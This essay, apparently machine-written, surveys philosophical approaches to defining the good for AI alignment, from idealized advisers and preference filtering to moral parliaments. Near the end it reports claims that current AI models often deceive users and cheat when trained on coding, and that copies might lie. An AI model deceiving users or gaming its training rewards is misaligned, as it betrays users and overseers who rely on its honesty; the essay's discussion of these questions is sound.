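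Peter Railton treated the informed person as an adviser. In his 1986 example, Lonnie feels ill while travelling abroad and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about his own body and situation and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie. Lonnie-Plus gives advice instead of choosing for himself because full knowledge can change what a person needs to do. For example, a man who wants to go to the cinema should look up when the film starts, but a fully informed version of him would not want to, because he would already know.

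David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could be such an adviser. To compare a monk's life with a soldier's, the adviser may need to have lived both, and living each may leave him unable to judge the other fairly. He could live one, forget it, live the next, and get all his memories back at the end. But remembering so many lives might drive him mad, or he might remember a life quite differently from how it felt. And an adviser who had lived a nearly perfect life might decide that an ordinary person was better off dead, as some people feel about their own lives after a bad injury. Sobel also pointed out that a person's informed self at thirty may disagree with their informed self at sixty.

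Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply that an engineer doesn't need a perfect adviser, because an AI's estimate of the good only has to lead somewhere people would like to live, while a definition of the good has to be right in every case. They would let many versions of a person vote and trade with each other, so that no single version had to remember every life. One reader asked why such a parliament should settle disagreements within a person if nobody accepts it as the final answer to disagreements between people.

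Another answer to Sobel appears in a long comment under the post, apparently by Yudkowsky. If he became a heroin addict, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. He thinks the AI should judge his life as an addict by the values he has now, rather than simply adopt whatever he would feel then.

That seems right about heroin, but a Red Guard could reason the same way about mercy. She might know that if she left the movement and taught small children for ten years, she would come to pity her victims. If her present values decide which future feelings count, she can dismiss that pity just as the heroin addict's craving is dismissed here. An AI that trusted her future feelings would get her case right, but it might then have to trust the addict's as well.

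Rosati (1995) doubts that an ideal adviser would have any authority over the person he advises. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she thinks a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about, and someone who has absorbed all those possible lives might care about very different things. She also argues that ideal-adviser theories identify people with their current motives, and so can't adequately account for personal ideals that conflict with those motives. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals are among their motives too. This is reasonable, though in Huck's case it gives more weight to the ideals he learned in Missouri.

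### A priest and an emperor

Reflection should help most when someone has decent values but wrong facts. The Aztec priest, for example, needs only to learn that the sun rises without human sacrifice.

Gibbard invented a much harder case, an ideally coherent Caligula who wants to cause as much suffering as he can. This emperor knows all the facts, reasons perfectly, has no conflicting wishes and is already the person he wishes to be. If he knew more, he would know more ways to hurt people, and if he thought faster, he would find them sooner.

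Growing up with other people might change him, but it might also teach him how to manipulate them. Steven Byrnes, in *Response to nostalgebraist*, says that attempts to persuade sociopaths to be kind tend to teach them manipulation instead. He thinks he got this from a popular book. The best-known evidence comes from a Canadian hospital that gave psychopathic patients intensive group therapy in the 1960s and 1970s. They later committed more violent crimes than similar men who had gone to prison. But the programme involved locking patients up together and giving some of them LSD, so it was not a fair test of moral argument.

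A moral realist can say that Caligula is wrong because other people's agony gives him a reason to stop, whether or not he cares about it. But nothing in his own thinking will reveal the error. Yudkowsky says that if there is a moral argument that anyone with an open mind would have to accept, his AI will discover it by predicting what people would conclude. That covers only moral truths that would move people, so a realist who believes that a perfectly rational person could hear the truth and remain unmoved can't rely on such predictions to find it.

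Sharon Street, the antirealist who used evolution against realism, discussed Caligula in 2009. She accepts that, given his values, he would have reason to torture people, but argues that he would be far stranger than we first imagine. A real person who claims to want only to make others suffer almost certainly has friends, fears and loyalties that conflict with that aim, so he has probably misunderstood what his own values imply. The rest of us have every reason to defend ourselves from someone like Caligula.

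Her point about real people is partly reassuring. Himmler doted on his daughter, and a wider sympathy could have grown from that love. But he had spent years reconciling his love for German children with the murder of Jewish ones, and he could have become perfectly consistent either by extending his affection to Jewish children or by getting rid of the pity he had left.

Byrnes is blunter in his reply to a blogger known as nostalgebraist, who had compared antirealists to a soldier who fights to the death for his side while admitting that he would have fought for the other if he had been born there. Byrnes accepts the comparison. He says that if he had been born a sadistic sociopath he would value suffering, but he wasn't, so he opposes it and intends to keep opposing it. By "good" he means a group of things that probably includes friendship, beauty, justice and an end to suffering. He agrees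 that he lists these things rather than others because he has a human brain.

The realist, Street and Byrnes would all want to stop Caligula, but none would expect persuasion to work. Yudkowsky would include Caligula's wishes along with everyone else's and expect the others to outweigh them. How safe that is depends on how similar other people's wishes would turn out to be.

### Whether people would agree in the end

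Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect agreement. He argued that the hostile wishes of groups that hate each other, such as Israelis and Palestinians or, in the past, Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, cancel out, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up.

This seems to depend on the sizes of the groups. In an invented example, 100 people belong to two groups that hate each other, and each person gives their own group's good a weight of 1 and the other group's good −0.5. If both groups have 50 members, the total support for either group's good is 50 minus 25, or 25, so people collectively want both groups to do well. But if one group has 90 members and the other has 10, support for the smaller group's good is 10 minus 45, or −35, so people collectively want the minority to suffer. Europe's Jews in the 1930s were in something like this position.

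Yudkowsky expects knowledge and reflection to remove much of the hatred first, and he may be right. His rule that a strong objection can block a weak majority would also protect the ten. But he came to think the AI might have to start without this rule, because a system that always requires compromise is very hard to change later.

In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith questions whether people would agree even if none of them felt hatred. He calls robust agreement after reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". People correct false beliefs about the world because experience eventually contradicts them. Nothing comparable corrects their values, so where each person's reflection ends may depend on where it starts.

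He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track for several stops through San Francisco, then end in opposite parts of the Bay Area. In ordinary life, nearly every morality says that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good, just as any of the trains will do for the shared stops. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both support many of the same charities today, but given complete control of the future, classical utilitarians might fill it with blissful minds and negative utilitarians might prefer it to be empty.

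Selfishness is a more ordinary obstacle. If Bob and Sally each mainly want things for themselves, they could reflect for a very long time, agree on every fact, and still want different things. Carlsmith also knows people who would be content with a future in which everyone repeats one perfect experience forever. Yudkowsky thinks such a future would be worth almost nothing. Carlsmith still believes that a great many people would do far better with the future than an AI that cared only about paperclips. He doubts that anyone should judge other people mainly by what they would do with absolute power.

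People can also reflect in more than one way. In an earlier essay, *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith lists several methods, including learning all the facts, imagining them vividly, removing biases, and holding a long argument or vote among different points of view. Gibbard's official might stay honest if he only learned the facts but become corrupt if he also imagined them vividly. Someone has to choose between these methods before reflection starts, using only the values they already have.

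### Leaving out cruel wishes

A simpler way to deal with Caligula is to ignore what he wants. The economist John Harsanyi, who helped develop modern utilitarianism, proposed leaving out preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view, a person who feels ill will towards others still belongs to the moral community, but that part of their personality does not.

Suppose a thousand people in a Roman arena each gain 1 unit of satisfaction from watching a prisoner die, and the prisoner loses 500. An AI that added up everyone's satisfaction would approve of the killing, since it raises the total by 500. Harsanyi's filter excludes the spectators' pleasure, so the killing lowers the total by 500. The filter would also protect the animals in Dai's example of the sadist, even if nearly everyone were a sadist.

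The computer scientist Stuart Russell took up Harsanyi's idea in *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposes that AIs learn what each person prefers, and he describes how much one person cares about another with a number much like our *w*. When the number is negative, he thinks designers may cautiously disregard it. He noted that pride and envy, which are much more common than sadism, have the same mathematical form, since an envious person is better off when someone else does worse.

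The sharing experiments suggest that the filter might also remove objections to unfairness. A child who refuses one sweet so that another child won't get four gives up something worth 1 + 4*w* to her. She will refuse if *w* is below −1/4, and the filter would then override her choice. But she may be refusing because she thinks the split is unfair, rather than out of spite. An AI would have to know her motive, and she may not know it herself.

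The filter would also have prevented only a small part of the cruelty in the historical cases, because most of it came from false beliefs or indifference, and Harsanyi's rule doesn't filter out either.

Russell goes further in a reply to the magazine editor Nathan Gardels, who had complained in *Human-Compatible AI* that no single set of values suits all peoples. Russell answers that nobody he knows of wants to install one. He says an AI could learn billions of separate sets of preferences, and could respect Chinese preferences when only Chinese people are affected and American ones when only Americans are. But he adds that a victim's right to life always outweighs a religious belief that requires killing them. This rule would have stopped the Aztec priest, but somebody has to put it in, and Russell says designers should avoid putting in moral rules.

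It is hard to say who should write such rules. American psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so a filter that experts drew up in 1960 might well have discarded gay people's wishes as sick. Himmler thought that pity for Jews was a weakness his officers had to overcome. The political philosopher Robert Goodin suggested in 1986 that people could do much of the filtering themselves, because they tend to drop the reasons they are ashamed of when they have to defend a policy in public. Himmler's speech at Posen partly supports this, since he told his officers that they would never speak of the killing in public. But Calhoun defended slavery in the Senate without embarrassment, because most of the people whose opinion he cared about agreed with him.

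### A parliament of moral views

Someone who follows Wei Dai's advice to keep their options open still has to make decisions in the meantime. In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a way to make them, based on work with his colleague Toby Ord. He imagines a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to how likely we think it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote. To stop a view with 51% of the seats from winning everything, Bostrom has the delegates negotiate as though each side's chance of winning a vote equalled its share of the seats.

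Suppose an AI gives 60% of the seats in the parliament to the view that only people matter and 40% to the view that animals matter equally. The parliament must vote on whether to ban a painful but slightly cheaper method of slaughter, and whether to build a hospital or an animal sanctuary. The first group has enough seats to win both votes, but its delegates think they have a 40% chance of losing the hospital. They hardly care about the price of meat, so they agree to the ban in exchange for the second group's votes for the hospital. Both groups do better by their own standards than they expected to without the deal.

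This parliament is more useful for daily decisions than the one Dale and Saad proposed, which consists of separate AIs and exists mainly to block dangerous actions. But it depends heavily on who allots the seats. Huck Finn might have given 95% of his seats to the morality of Missouri and 5% to the suspicion that nobody should own Jim. The smaller party would have needed to trade votes on other questions to get its way, and on the raft there were no other questions.

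### Whether AI models have grasped the good

All of these methods assume that people's present values are the best place to start. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, thinks there may now be a better starting point. In a written conversation published as *Dialogue* (2026), he argues that between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading AI models went beyond mirroring human values and grasped what it is to be good. He calls goodness a natural abstraction, meaning a concept that any sufficiently capable learner would arrive at, as alien mathematicians would presumably arrive at calculus.

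He concedes that the models often deceive their users and would not put them in charge of critical systems. He compares them to a student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in exams. Such a student makes different mistakes from one who has only memorized the rules, and improves faster with practice. He blames much of the deception on how companies train models to write code, because that training can reward cheating.

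His opponent, whom commenters call Gabriel, denies that any human or machine has found such a concept. If people or models understood goodness, he would expect them to have made progress on abortion, eugenics, better constitutions and how to raise children. Davidad points to the rights to life and property, the rule of law and animal welfare as problems people have largely solved. Gabriel replies that these rights are full of exceptions, which show how little we understand them.

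Gabriel also thinks davidad is looking for goodness in the wrong place, because what people have learned about it lies mostly in how they have built their societies, not in any one person's ability to sound moral. He thinks most people would behave terribly with enormous power, and he expects the same of Claude or a society of its copies. Davidad answers that no single copy has much of an advantage over the millions of others, but Gabriel expects that a million copies would still lie to him.

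The history of Reserve Police Battalion 101 supports Gabriel on this, since its men had lived peacefully under ordinary laws until their institutions told them to kill. Nobody could have predicted this by asking them about right and wrong. In Byrnes's more cheerful example, companies routinely cooperate without caring about each other's profits for their own sake, because contracts, audits and reputations make honesty profitable. But institutions can accumulate bad values as well as good ones, as with Missouri's laws on slavery, which had also been built up over generations.

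In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (published online in 2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a related conclusion. They think an AI should follow standards suited to its role, such as that of an assistant, and agreed on by the people it affects, rather than aim at the preferences of its user, its developer or humanity as a whole. People expect something similar of a doctor or a judge. Nobody would then have to work out what humanity would want after centuries of reflection, but anyone the negotiators left out, such as slaves in Missouri, would have no protection.

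Davidad's evidence is hard for others to check. He says that benchmarks don't capture what he means, and that a person with more than a thousand hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. His confidence returned after long conversations with the models. Gabriel worries that anyone who spends that long with something gradually takes on its associations and tastes, however careful they are. Davidad agrees that if he had only wanted to protect his judgement, he would have stayed away from the models. He faces the same difficulty as the Red Guard, because the influence he needs to assess may have changed the judgement he uses to assess it.

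A commenter on the *Dialogue* suggested a more public test, which is to compare a model's answers in different languages. The model may have only learned what each culture calls good and repeat the view of whichever culture dominates. The commenter reported that some versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek repeated Russia's position on the war in Ukraine, and that earlier versions moralized more about drug use when asked in Russian. A model that had grasped the good should give the same answer in every language, but so might one whose developers had trained it thoroughly in one country's values.

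The commenter also asked whether the Aztecs had a different idea of the good or only a false belief about the gods. If they only had a false belief, a model could in principle correct it and find values much like ours underneath. To test this on slavery, researchers could train a model only on texts from Missouri before 1845 and ask it whether Huck should hand Jim over. If it answered no, that would give davidad's view some support, although the model might just have picked up the answer from abolitionist pamphlets in those texts.
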